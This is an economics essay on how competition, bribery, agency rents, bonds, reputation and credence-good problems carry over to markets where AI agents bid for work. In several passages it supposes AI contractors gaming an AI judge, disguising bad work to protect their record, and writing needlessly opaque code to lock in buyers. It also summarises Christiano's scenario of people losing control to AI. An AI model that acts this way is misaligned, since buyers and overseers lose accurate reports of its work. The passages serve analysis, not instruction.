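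Unlike a bribed official, who favours only the contractor that pays the largest bribe, an AI judge that overrates bids containing a certain phrase favours every contractor that uses it. If all the contractors used the phrase, they would all get the same bonus and the best bid would still win. The danger is greatest when only a few use it, or when it raises the scores of bad work more than good.

Bribes can also help contractors avoid competing at all. *Corruption and Competition in Procurement Auctions* (Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier, 2005) models auctions in which a firm can pay an official for the chance to change its bid. Suppose two contractors each ask for 100. If one cuts its price to 90, the other can bribe the official and lower its own bid to 89. The first contractor then gains nothing from the cut, so it has little reason to make one, and prices could stay high.

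Compte and colleagues find that the price can rise by far more than the bribe, because the official's favour helps the firms collude. They also describe conditions under which controls on corruption restore price competition. In an online market, sealed bids that nobody can open or change before the deadline would prevent this particular favour.

### Does more competition reduce corruption?

The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1996 that reforms which make an economy more competitive generally reduce the incentive for corruption. The reasoning, which resembles the four-step argument, is that competition reduces rents and so leaves less money for bribes. In *Corruption and competition in procurement*, Celentani and Ganuza (2002) built a model in which more competition can increase corruption.

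In their model, the official who runs the auction also checks the finished work. Some officials are more reluctant than others to become corrupt. A corrupt official picks one firm at random and offers to let it win at a good price and deliver poor work, which the official will certify as good. In return, the official demands the largest bribe the firm will accept.

The firm compares this deal with what it could expect to earn from honest bidding. Suppose the price is 75, a fake costs 5 and there are no fines, so a corrupt deal earns the firm 70 before the bribe. If the firm expects to earn 4 from honest bidding, it will pay a bribe of up to 66. If more competitors reduce its expected profit from honest bidding to 1, it will pay up to 69. The official then gains more from corruption, so more officials find it worthwhile.

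More competition also lowers the price of each unit of quality, which leaves less to share, but it leads the buyer to order higher quality, which raises the total payment. With the cost and value functions that Celentani and Ganuza chose, these two effects cancel exactly, so corruption rises with the number of bidders. They stress that other functions could give a different answer, and that the buyer may still gain from more bidders even if corruption rises.

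They also conclude that corruption rises when the buyer hires officials who are better at checking quality. The buyer then asks for higher quality and pays more for it, which makes a false certificate more valuable. By the same reasoning, a better AI judge might encourage buyers to make larger payments depend on its verdict, and so give contractors more reason to look for its remaining weaknesses.

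*Corruption and Renegotiation in Procurement* (Arozamena, Ganuza and Weinschelbaum, 2025) comes closer to the underbidding example. In its model, one firm can bribe the official who will manage the contract after the auction. If something unforeseen forces a renegotiation, the official will let that firm keep the whole gain. The firm lowers its bid by the extra income it expects, much as the contractor with the persuasive report did. It wins more often, sometimes against a more efficient rival. The price is lower at the auction but higher by the end of the contract.

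Suppose the official's help is worth 5 to a contractor that wins, and that costs are evenly spread between 50 and 70. With four bidders, the corrupt contractor wins half of the auctions instead of a quarter. If costs were spread between 55 and 65, it would win 73% of them. The formula that Arozamena and colleagues derive gives the amount that the official's help adds to the contractor's expected profit, before it knows its cost:

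| Bidders | Costs between 50 and 70 | Costs between 55 and 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The contractor will pay a smaller bribe when it has more rivals, because it is more likely to lose to a very cheap one even with the official's help. It will pay a larger bribe when costs are close together, because an advantage of 5 decides more auctions. Both changes make a market more competitive and reduce the winner's honest surplus, but they have opposite effects on corruption.

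The same table applies to a trick that fools an AI judge, if the trick is worth 5 to the winner and only one contractor knows it. Inviting more agents to bid would make the trick less valuable. But if most agents ran on the same few models and had nearly the same costs, a small advantage in passing the evaluation would decide many auctions.

Celentani and Ganuza disagree with Arozamena and colleagues about the effect of more bidders, mainly because the bribes in their models buy different things. In the first model, the official can guarantee the contract to a firm, so more rivals make honest bidding less attractive and bribery more attractive. In the second, the firm still has to win the auction, and more rivals reduce its chance of winning and benefiting from the bribe. The second model fits a contractor that fools the evaluator only after winning. If the same AI judge both chose the winner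 and approved its work, the first model would fit better.

Arozamena and colleagues cite Odebrecht as an example of their mechanism. The construction company paid $788 million in bribes to about 600 politicians and public servants in ten Latin American countries between 2001 and 2016. In return, it mainly received higher prices when contracts were renegotiated, and Campos and colleagues found that it earned more from renegotiation on projects with evidence of corruption. Odebrecht increased its contracts more than eightfold between 2003 and 2016, in an industry with strong competition and low profits. The case fits the model well, but it is a single company, and its growth may have had other causes.

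Comparisons between countries give some support to Rose-Ackerman. Celentani and Ganuza describe several studies that found less corruption in countries more open to trade. In African data, however, Laffont and N'Guessan found that openness was associated with less corruption only where corruption was already low, and with more corruption elsewhere. Openness to trade is also a very indirect measure of how many firms bid for a contract or how similar their costs are.

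## Which rents survive competitive bidding, and do any of them protect quality?

A contractor may take care only because it has a rent to lose, and in that case the buyer gains nothing by accepting a lower bid. If rents only funded bribes, the buyer would want to minimize them.

### The dispute over AI agency rents

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of the future to AI systems. In the first part of his story, the systems become very good at pursuing things people can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints, and these measures increasingly diverge from what people want. In the second part, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake.

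*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) treats the worry that smarter AI agents would leave people worse off as a claim about **agency rents**. These are what an agent earns beyond the cost of its services because nobody else can see everything it knows and does. Robin Hanson thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so an AI system that produced twice as much would also keep twice as much. For people to end up worse off, rents would have to grow far faster than that, and he knew of no support for this in the economic literature. Economists had found that agency problems get harder when actions are more hidden, results are noisier, or agents are more unusual or better able to coordinate. They hadn't found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Agents in most of their models are already perfectly rational, and the rents are usually modest. Hanson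 gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously be worse off with cleverer advisers.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his story needed extreme rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich. People would then lose influence relative to the AI systems even while growing richer, and would become poorer in absolute terms only if a conflict followed.

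Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature is consistent with AI agents earning some rents but contains little evidence about their size. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They also noted that results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

They had written that Hanson saw the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson objected in a comment, "I didn't say that." He had written that "the burden of 'proof' (really argument) should lie on those" who consider the AI case radically different from the cases economists have studied. He was asking for an argument, which is weaker than claiming the literature had settled the matter.

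Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems could become rich only through rents, so it matters whether competition would remove those rents. Carlier and Davidson expected competition to help, because copying an AI system is much easier than training another human worker.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, asked in the comments why competitive bidding wouldn't remove rents entirely. If an agent earns a rent because nobody can see how hard it works, its rivals should offer to work for less until the rent is gone. He pointed to a standard model with hidden effort in which the agent earns no rent. In response, the review's claim that AI agents "will" get some rents was changed to say that they "could". But Dai still wanted to see a model in which poor monitoring creates a rent that isn't really due to a lack of rivals.

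### Why rivals can't bid the rent away

Such a model needs only one more assumption, **limited liability**, which caps what the buyer can make a contractor lose.

Suppose the buyer covers a contractor's basic running costs in advance, so the only remaining cost is extra care, which costs 8 and raises the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. The buyer can't see whether the contractor has taken care, but it can pay a bonus for a pass. Care raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.4, so the contractor takes care only if 0.4 times the bonus is at least 8, which means the bonus must be at least 20. With a bonus of 20, a careful contractor receives 18 on average, spends 8 on care and keeps 10.

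Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general formulas:

minimum bonus = cost of care / (chance of passing with care − chance without)

rent = chance of passing without care × minimum bonus

A careless contractor would collect the bonus of 20 half the time by luck, earning 10 on average. To get careful work, the buyer has to make it at least as profitable, so a careful contractor earns a rent of 10.

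Suppose a rival offers to do the same job for a bonus of 15. The rival would still make money, but taking care would cost it 8 and be worth only 6 to it, so it would not take care. It could promise to take care, but the buyer can't check. A buyer that understands this will reject the lower bid, no matter how many rivals offer it.

Dai was right that hidden effort alone doesn't create a rent. If the contractor could pay 10 after a fail and receive 10 after a pass, the two payments would still differ by 20, but the contractor would receive 8 on average, which just covers the cost of care. The rent appears only when the contractor can't or won't pay after a fail, because the buyer then has to create the whole difference with a reward.

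The rent can also lead a buyer to forgo care that is worth more than it costs. If a pass is worth 40 to the buyer, care adds 16 to the average value of the work and costs 8. But the buyer keeps an average of 0.9 × (40 − 20) = 18 if it pays the bonus of 20, and 0.5 × 40 = 20 if it pays no bonus and accepts careless work. The buyer will pay for care only if a pass is worth at least 45.

*Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) comes closest to what Dai asked for. It models investors who hire fund managers. There are at least as many managers as investors, and the investor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the managers have no bargaining power. They still earn a rent because they have limited liability and the investor can't see whether they work.

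In Biais and Landier's model, managers earn a larger rent on more complex tasks because those tasks take more effort, which gives them a reason to learn complicated methods. If investors could search for managers without cost or delay, they would hire only those whose methods left them the highest return after rent. Competition would limit complexity, but the rent needed to make a manager work would remain. With search costs, each generation of managers can choose slightly more complex methods than the last, and rents rise over time. In data on US firms from 2010 to 2016, pay grew faster in industries where two rough measures of complexity also grew faster, though Biais and Landier don't claim that one caused the other.

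The same logic appears in the model by Sreenivas and Larson, in which the buyer pays an agent a share of the value of its output. Suppose that the best possible output is worth 100 and that the agent spends nothing on tokens unless its share exceeds 4%. Their equations then give these results for different shares:

| Agent's share | Value of the output | Agent's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
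| 5% | 20 | 0.1 | 19 |
| 10% | 60 | 2.3 | 54 |
| 20% | 80 | 9.6 | 64 |
| 30% | 86.7 | 17.9 | 60.7 |

The buyer does best by offering 20%, which leaves the agent a profit of 9.6. An agent that offered to work for 10% would still make money, but the buyer would lose 10 by accepting.

This kind of rent is separate from the information rent that a contractor keeps because the buyer doesn't know its costs. Many jobs involve both hidden costs and hidden effort. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study a buyer that knows neither the seller's costs nor its effort. They find that the best contract always combines features of the solutions to each problem alone, even when production and effort are technically unrelated. A buyer therefore generally can't use an auction to address costs and then add a separately designed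 bonus to encourage care.

### When the contractor's own costs act as a bond

In the escrow markets described earlier, the contractor pays its own running costs and recovers them only if the work passes. This can make the rent unnecessary. Suppose that the basic work costs 52 and care costs another 8, with the same chances of passing as before. A careful contractor breaks even on average at a price of 60 / 0.9, or about 66.7. At that price, care raises its expected payment by 0.4 × 66.7 = 26.7, which is more than the 8 it costs. The contractor therefore takes care without earning any profit, because it has already put 52 of its own money at risk.

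But this works only if the contractor can't avoid the basic work as well. At the honest break-even price of 75 in the running example, honest work earns nothing, while the fake that costs 5 and passes with probability 0.3 earns 17.5. Honest work becomes as profitable as the fake only at a price of 110, where each earns 28:

- Honest work: 0.8 × 110 − 60 = 28
- Fake: 0.3 × 110 − 5 = 28

If bidding pushes the price below 110, any contractor that cares only about money will do better by faking the work than by doing it honestly. The buyer therefore has to leave the winner a surplus of 28 or find another way to make faking unprofitable.

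A better evaluation would reduce this surplus. If fakes passed only one time in ten, a price of about 78.6 would make honest work as profitable as faking, and the surplus would fall to about 2.9. Competition between contractors also reduces the surplus somewhat when some contractors' work is easier to check than others'. Carlier and Davidson quote an argument by Biais and Landier that a principal who could auction a job among otherwise identical agents would pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, and hence the smallest rent.

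### Can an AI contractor post a bond?

The buyer could also charge the winning bidder for the job in advance. In the first example, the right to earn a bonus of 20 is worth 10 to a careful contractor, so competing contractors would bid up to 10 for it. The winner would pay 10 at the start, spend 8 on care and receive 18 on average, for an expected profit of zero, but it would still earn 20 more by passing than by failing.

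A deposit of 28 that the contractor forfeits after a fail brings honest work and the fake to the same break-even price of 82, as the penalty of 28 did in the previous section. The contractor's stake is then 82 + 28 = 110, the same as at a price of 110 with no deposit. In both examples, the bond transfers the rent to the buyer and leaves the contractor with just as much reason to want a good verdict.

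Economists have long objected to theories in which employers pay high wages to keep workers honest. They argue that if workers could post a bond by paying for their jobs in advance, employers wouldn't need to overpay them. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, call this the most important theoretical criticism, but note that explicit upfront bonds are quite rare.

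An employer can get part of the same effect by paying less at first and more later, since a worker who leaves early loses the later pay. Biais and Landier show how much deferring pay can achieve. Suppose that a manager must earn 10 from a successful year for working to be worthwhile, and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. An investor who hires the manager for two years can pay 1 after the first success and 10 after the second. The first year's incentive comes almost entirely from the second year's pay. The two payments are worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 to the manager at the start, so deferring pay lets the rent for one year motivate two years of work, but doesn't remove the rent.

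An AI agent has only the money somebody gives it, so in practice its owner would have to provide the deposit, perhaps through an account that the agent controls. A large AI company could easily do this for a job that pays 82, but it would be harder for a small owner whose agent works on hundreds of jobs at once, because each deposit stays locked up until the verdict. If disputes take nine days, as one did on NEAR AI's market, an agent that starts 100 jobs a day and has every job disputed would need 900 deposits of 28, or 25,200 in total.

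The contractor also has to trust the evaluator. A buyer that both evaluates the work and keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject good work. Even with an honest evaluator, a fifth of the jobs done honestly in the running example fail, and the contractor loses the deposit on each.

AI may make some of these problems easier to solve. Shahidi and Rusak expect AI agents to reduce the cost of enforcing contracts and verifying identities. Reliably identifying owners would make it easier to collect debts from them and harder for an owner with a bad record to return under a new name.

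### Future profits as a reason for good work

A contractor that expects to keep working for a buyer has more to lose than the payment for one job. Suppose that it can gain 9 once by doing a job badly, that the buyer discovers this before the next job, and that the buyer then never hires it again. Suppose also that it values each period's money at 0.9 of the previous period's. A rent of r in every later period is worth

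r × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9r

so the contractor does good work only if r is at least 1.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) uses this condition to explain why customers might willingly pay more than the competitive price. In its model, customers can't judge quality before buying, no court enforces promises about it, and a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. At the competitive price, every firm cheats, because the future sales it loses would have earned no profit. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything better than the lowest quality.

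The market can supply high quality only if the price includes a premium. Firms can't compete the premium away, because customers conclude that a firm asking for less would cheat them. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the valuable materials customers entrust to them. A buyer that always hires the lowest bidder can't benefit from this mechanism, because that bidder has the least to lose by cheating.

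New firms will still want a share of the premium. In the example, the right to earn 1 on the current job and on every later one is worth 10. Since firms can't attract customers by cutting the price, they compete by spending on things that would lose their value if the firm were caught cheating, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. Once each firm has spent 10 this way, its lifetime profit is zero. But after it has been paid for its first job, it still has future income worth 9 to lose, so it still has a reason to do good work.

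The mechanism fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end. A contractor has no future rent to lose on its last job, so it cheats, and the buyer won't pay for quality on that job. The contractor then has no future rent to lose on the second-to-last job either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. Klein and Leffler note that premiums can still work if nobody knows the exact end date. Developers replace AI models often and sometimes announce the date in advance, so a particular model's reputation may not be worth much, though its owner's reputation could last longer.

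Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) applied similar reasoning to employment in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. A worker who shirks risks losing the job, but if every employer pays the same wage and jobs are plentiful, the worker can immediately find another just as good. Employers therefore pay more than they need to attract workers. When they all do so, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly.

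In their model, the wage must exceed the cost of effort and any unemployment benefit by at least:

(cost of effort / rate of detection) × (rate of job loss for other reasons / unemployment rate + interest rate)

Suppose that effort costs 8 a month, the monthly rate of detection is 0.5, workers lose their jobs for other reasons at a rate of 2% a month, and the interest rate is 1% a month. The premium must then be at least about 6.6 with 5% unemployment and 3.4 with 10%. It grows without limit as unemployment approaches zero.

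Unemployed workers would accept less than the going wage, but they "cannot make a credible promise not to shirk at such wages". The rival that offered to work for a bonus of 15 had the same problem. In a market for AI agents, agents waiting for work would be the equivalent of the unemployed. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that dismissal carries no stigma, which would be true if owners could freely replace their agents' accounts. If records followed the owners, a dismissed contractor would find it harder to get another job, and a smaller premium would be enough to deter shirking.

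### How many bidders should a buyer invite?

An auction already leaves the winner some surplus, and the prospect of earning it in later auctions can keep contractors honest. This gives a buyer a reason to limit the number of bidders.

Suppose again that costs are evenly spread between 50 and 70, that each contractor draws a new cost for every job, and that the buyer excludes any contractor that does a job badly. More bidders reduce both the winner's surplus and each contractor's chance of winning. With the discount factor of 0.9, the future auctions are worth the following amounts to a contractor:

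| Bidders | Average price | Average surplus per auction for each bidder | Value of all future auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.3 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 58 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 54 | 0.2 | 2 |

If a contractor can gain 9 by doing a job badly, the buyer can invite at most four bidders without making cheating worthwhile. With nine bidders, the work would get worse, and contractors would bid lower because they expected to gain from cheating. The price would therefore fall by more than the 4 it would fall if the work stayed the same, and the buyer might think that the auction was working better.

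In *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening* (2009), Giacomo Calzolari and Giancarlo Spagnolo model a buyer who repeatedly hires one of several suppliers and can't write some aspects of quality into an enforceable contract. When those aspects are important, the buyer does best to invite bids only from a limited group of loyal suppliers, even though a wider auction would find cheaper ones. The case for restricting competition largely disappears when quality is easy to specify and check.

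### AI agents that check their answers

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies the theory of reputation to AI agents that buy answers from a language model and resell them. An agent can pay to verify an answer, which makes a hallucination, or false answer, less likely, but the user can't see whether it has done so. If the answer is false, the relationship ends and the agent loses its future profits.

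Competition lowers the price only until a further cut would make verification unprofitable for the agent. The remaining price is:

price = fee for the language model + cost of verification + markup

The markup has to be high enough that losing it would hurt the agent more than paying for verification. If the agent places no value on the future, no markup is high enough. The agent then verifies nothing, and competition drives the price down to the fee for the language model.

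In Iyidogan and Ozkes's numerical example, a language model costs 0.05 per answer and gets 20% of its answers wrong. An agent can halve the error rate by spending 0.125 on verification. With a discount factor of 0.95, their formula gives a markup of about 0.19 and a total price of about 0.36, so more than half of the price is profit, however many agents compete. With a discount factor of 0.75, the markup would have to be about 0.54, because the agent would care less about losing future business.

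Verification rises with the share of users who would suffer greatly from a false answer. In the example, agents switch to a more expensive and more accurate language model once these users make up just over a quarter of the market. Iyidogan and Ozkes therefore expect answers in fields such as law and medicine to be better verified and more expensive.

This is a theoretical model, and nobody has yet shown that real AI agents respond to future profits in this way. It also assumes that users always notice a false answer, but a user who asks for a legal precedent may not discover for months that the case doesn't exist.

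### When it is cheaper to fake the record

The future rent that makes a contractor careful also gives it a reason to hide bad work. In the earlier example, a contractor with future income worth 9 would pay up to 9 to keep the buyer from discovering a failure.

A larger rent doesn't protect quality if the contractor can preserve its record just as well by disguising bad work. Suppose good work costs 9 more than bad work, and the contractor can make bad work look good for 2 with no risk of discovery. Both choices preserve the same future income, so the contractor prefers the disguise because it is cheaper, whether the rent is 1 or 100.

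The size of the rent starts to matter if the buyer sometimes discovers the trick. With a 20% chance of discovery, the trick costs 2 plus a fifth of the contractor's future income. Good work is then cheaper if that future income is worth more than 35, which takes a rent of about 3.9 per period. With a 50% chance of discovery, it takes a rent of about 1.6. High pay and repeated work can therefore protect quality in software, where faults often surface when people use the code, but they are less reliable for a report that nobody will check again.

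### Low first bids

Some rents appear only after the buyer has chosen a contractor. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that a service can have a competitive price even if only one firm provides it. A city needs only one water network, but many firms can bid to run it, and the city can choose the firm that promises the lowest price.

Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that the competition may not last beyond the first contract. The winner learns how to do the job, trains its staff and installs equipment that would be difficult to transfer, so its rivals are no longer on equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal. Williamson described a cable television franchise in Oakland, California, where the winner offered basic service for $1.70 a month, about half the next-lowest bid. The company then ran into delays and higher costs than expected, and the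 city accepted easier terms rather than start again with another firm.

If bidders expect an advantage at renewal, they compete for it in the first auction. Suppose that an AI contractor writes a new payment module for 60, and that the buyer will later order three extensions to different parts of it. Each extension costs the original contractor 60. It costs a rival 70, because the rival first has to study that part of the code. The buyer pays on delivery, so the original contractor can charge just under 70 for each extension and make a profit of about 10. To win these profits, bidders will go as low as 30 for the original module:

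| Job | Cost | Price | Profit | Future profit still at stake after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original module | 60 | 30 | −30 | 30 |
| First extension | 60 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Second extension | 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Third extension | 60 | 70 | 10 | 0 |

The contractor makes no profit over all four jobs. But once it has finished the first one, it can recover the 30 it lost there only through the extensions. If a bad verdict on the module would lead the buyer to hire someone else, the contractor has 30 at stake in that verdict, even though the buyer has already paid for the module.

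The stake would be larger if payment for the module also depended on the verdict. If honest work passed with probability 0.8 and only a pass led to the extensions, the break-even bid would be 45. A pass would then be worth 45 in payment and 30 in later profit. The total of 75 is the same stake as in the original example, where the contractor charged 75 and expected no further work.

The advantage would be worth less if a rival could learn the whole module by doing one extension. The rival would then also bid low for the first extension, hoping to profit from the others, and the contractor would have to match it. The original contractor's advantage would be worth 10 in total instead of 30.

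The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo studied a real market of this kind in *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). Auditors sometimes charged new clients less than the first audit cost to perform. US regulators worried that such an auditor would then overlook problems in the client's accounts to keep the client and recover the loss. DeAngelo agreed that the auditor had a reason to please the client, but argued that the low first fee didn't cause it. By the time the auditor decides what to report, it has already lost that money, so only the profit it expects from later audits affects its choice.

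Her argument implies that banning low first bids wouldn't make a contractor more independent. If the buyer of the payment module had to pay at least 60 for the original job, the winner would make a lifetime profit of 30 instead of zero, and would still have 30 to lose from a bad verdict. To reduce that stake, the buyer would have to reduce the contractor's advantage in the later jobs.

In a companion paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), DeAngelo argued that future profits from other clients can make an auditor more honest. Suppose an auditor has 20 clients, each worth 30 in future profits. It loses 30 if it refuses to approve one client's false accounts, but all 600 if it approves them and the public finds out. It does better to refuse if the chance of exposure is more than 5%. An auditor with only that client would approve the accounts unless exposure were certain. An AI contractor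 that serves many independent buyers might be more reliable for the same reason, if those buyers learn about each other's bad experiences.

Changes to a contract can also create profits after the award, since the buyer can't easily switch suppliers halfway through a job. A contractor that expects such profits will bid less. But changes may also bring arguments and delays that cost the contractor more than it gains. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis used bids for highway paving contracts in California to estimate these costs at between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, much more than the profit that firms earned from private information and market power. Contractors expected these costs and raised their bids to cover them. Incomplete contracts therefore don't always lead to low first bids, and a buyer that often changes its mind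 may face higher ones.

### What could make an AI contractor hard to replace?

An incumbent's most obvious advantage is knowledge of the buyer's code. An agent that has repaired a payment module may have kept notes on how the module's parts fit together, which tests are unreliable and which earlier repairs failed. Its owner may also have trained a model on the buyer's data or obtained security clearance for the agent. A rival would have to repeat this work.

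On many jobs, an AI incumbent will have a smaller advantage than a human one. A new agent can read a large amount of code in minutes, and if reading the module costs 2, the incumbent can charge only about 2 more than its rivals. Written notes are also easy to copy, so the buyer can require the contractor to hand them over with the code. A model trained on the buyer's data would be harder to transfer, particularly if the owner's contract with the model's developer didn't allow it.

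A contractor can also create its own advantage. It could write code that passes every test but is hard for other agents to understand, or leave out documentation that a rival would need. Similarly, the fund managers in Biais and Landier choose complicated methods because these bring larger rents. If unnecessary complexity added 10 to a rival's cost on each of three later jobs, it would be worth up to 30 to the contractor, even if the first auction had left it no profit.

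## Does competition make sellers of hard-to-check work more honest?

Competition keeps contractors honest only if the buyer can compare what they offer. That is hard when the contractor knows better than the buyer what the job requires. A firm with a faulty payment module may not know whether it needs a patch or a rewrite. If the firm buys the rewrite and the module then works, it still can't tell whether a patch would have been enough.

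Economists call such a service a **credence good** because the buyer has to trust the seller about its quality or necessity, even after receiving it. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family was.

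A seller of a credence good can cheat in three ways:

- **Undertreatment** is doing too little to solve the problem.
- **Overtreatment** is doing more than the problem needs.
- **Overcharging** is billing for more than the seller did.

### Equal markups

Researchers have tested these kinds of cheating in a simple market. A buyer has either a small problem or a large one, with equal probability, and only sellers can tell which. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems. A large treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. The buyer gains 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't. Each seller sets a price for each treatment before the buyer chooses a seller.

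Suppose first that the buyer can see which treatment it received, so the seller can't bill for one and deliver the other. At prices of 3 for a small treatment and 7 for a large one, the seller makes 1 either way (3 − 2 or 7 − 6), so it gains nothing by misreporting the problem.

| Price of small / large treatment | Seller's markup on small / large | What the seller does | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
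| 6 / 10 | 4 / 4 | Gives the treatment the buyer needs | 2 |
| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | Gives the treatment the buyer needs | 5 |
| 3 / 6 | 1 / 0 | Always gives the small treatment | 2 |
| 2 / 7 | 0 / 1 | Always gives the large treatment | 3 |

The seller is honest when the two markups are equal, whether they are high or low. A seller without rivals would charge 6 and 10 and keep a surplus of 4, but it would have no more reason to lie than a seller that keeps 1.

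A lower price can even make lying profitable. If a seller cuts the price of the large treatment from 7 to 6, its average profit from selling honestly falls from 1 to 0.5. But it now makes 1 more on a small treatment than on a large one, so it sells everyone the small one, and the half of buyers who needed the large one pay 3 and still have their problem.

In the running example, a contractor with no expected profit still had 75 at stake in the verdict. By contrast, a seller with equal markups has a surplus but no stake in the diagnosis. The agent that advised the firm on whether to go ahead with a rewrite would get no work if the firm decided against it, so it was indifferent only if its surplus on the rewrite was zero. Here the seller gets one job or the other, so it is indifferent as long as it earns the same surplus on both.

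Charging a percentage on top of costs doesn't produce equal markups. An agent that added 50% to computing costs of 2 and 6 would charge 3 and 9, so it would earn 2 more by recommending the large treatment. Adding the same fixed fee to every job would keep the markups equal.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show why sellers should choose equal markups voluntarily. If a seller charges 2 for the small treatment and 7 for the large one, buyers who understand its incentives expect it to give everybody the large treatment. They gain 3 on average and the seller gains 1. If the seller switched to 5 and 9, it would become honest and stop wasting money on unnecessary large treatments. Buyers would still gain 3 on average, but the seller would gain 3 as well. This reasoning applies with or without rivals, so competition only pushes the prices down from 5 and 9 towards 3 and 7.

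The argument assumes that buyers know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. It may be stronger still for AI agents, since the models in *MarketBench* couldn't forecast even their own token use. The argument also assumes that a seller with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth.

The outcome changes if the buyer can't see which treatment it received. The seller then earns the most by giving the small treatment and charging for the large one. Giving the small treatment to a buyer with a large problem saves the seller 4, whether the price is 8 or 3. Competition can reduce what the seller earns but doesn't change this saving.

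Under a third possible rule, liability, the seller must solve the problem. The seller can still overcharge, so buyers look only at the higher of the two prices, which in effect becomes a flat fee. The seller then earns the most by choosing the cheapest treatment that works. Since the average cost is 4, competing sellers that set prices in whole numbers would charge about 5.

### What people did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this market with 936 students, who earned an average of 14 euros. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. In half the conditions, they paired each buyer with one seller at random, and the buyer could only accept or refuse that seller's prices. In the other half, buyers could choose among all four sellers. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6.

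The table shows the results when buyers couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Safeguard | Choice of sellers | Buyers who traded | Price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45% | 7.08 | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| None | Yes | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 79% | 13% |
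| Buyer sees the treatment | No | 50% | 6.44 | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Buyer sees the treatment | Yes | 88% | 5.19 | 53% | Impossible | 34% |
| Liability | No | 82% | 7.77 | Impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Liability | Yes | 99% | 5.42 | Impossible | 70% | 92% |

Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more buyers into the market. Without safeguards, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition neither reduced nor increased cheating overall.

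Part of the reason is that competition cut honest sellers' surplus much more than it cut the reward for cheating. When buyers could see the treatment but could not choose their seller, they accepted average prices of 5.84 for a small treatment and 7.70 for a large one. The markups were 3.84 and 1.70, so a seller gained 2.14 by undertreating. With competition, the markups fell to 2.06 and 0.41, and the gain from undertreating fell by less than a quarter, to 1.65. The average surplus of an honest seller fell by more than half, from about 2.8 to 1.2.

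Liability had a much larger effect, raising efficiency from 18% to 84% even without competition. But the software prevented liable sellers from undertreating, so the experiment shows the value of a perfectly enforced rule and leaves open how to enforce one. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to prove that the seller didn't solve the problem. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a patient can hardly prove to a court that they are still in pain. Liability for an AI contractor would likewise depend on a verdict that the contractor can't distort.

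Letting buyers see the treatment should have worked as well as liability, but without competition it made almost no difference. Only about 4% of the sellers' offers had equal markups. The most common prices were 6 for a small treatment and 8 for a large one. These look fair because an honest seller and its buyer would each earn 3 on average, but the seller earns 4 on a small treatment and only 2 on a large one.

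Sellers who had chosen equal markups still overtreated 40% of the buyers with small problems. The most common such prices were 4 for the small treatment and 8 for the large one, which earn the seller 2 either way. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 if the seller treats it honestly, but only 2, the same as the seller, if the seller overtreats. Since the seller earns the same either way, a motive such as resentment at earning less than the buyer can decide whether it overtreats.

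In the condition with no safeguards and no competition, 13 of 48 sellers gave the small treatment and charged for the large one every time. About as many gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though being honest cost them money.

Dulleck and colleagues also let some buyers keep track of how each seller had treated them. Without other safeguards or competition, this reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%. Buyers also became more willing to trust sellers, and trade increased, but undertreatment remained at 56%, so sellers were no more likely to solve buyers' problems.

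Reputation and competition worked much better in experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always discovered poor quality. Sellers there delivered good work to keep their customers. In the credence goods market, a buyer with a small problem is satisfied with the small treatment and never learns that the seller would have given the same treatment for a large problem. Competition for repeat business can therefore make sellers more honest, but only if buyers find out when sellers cheat them.

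### The same market with AI agents

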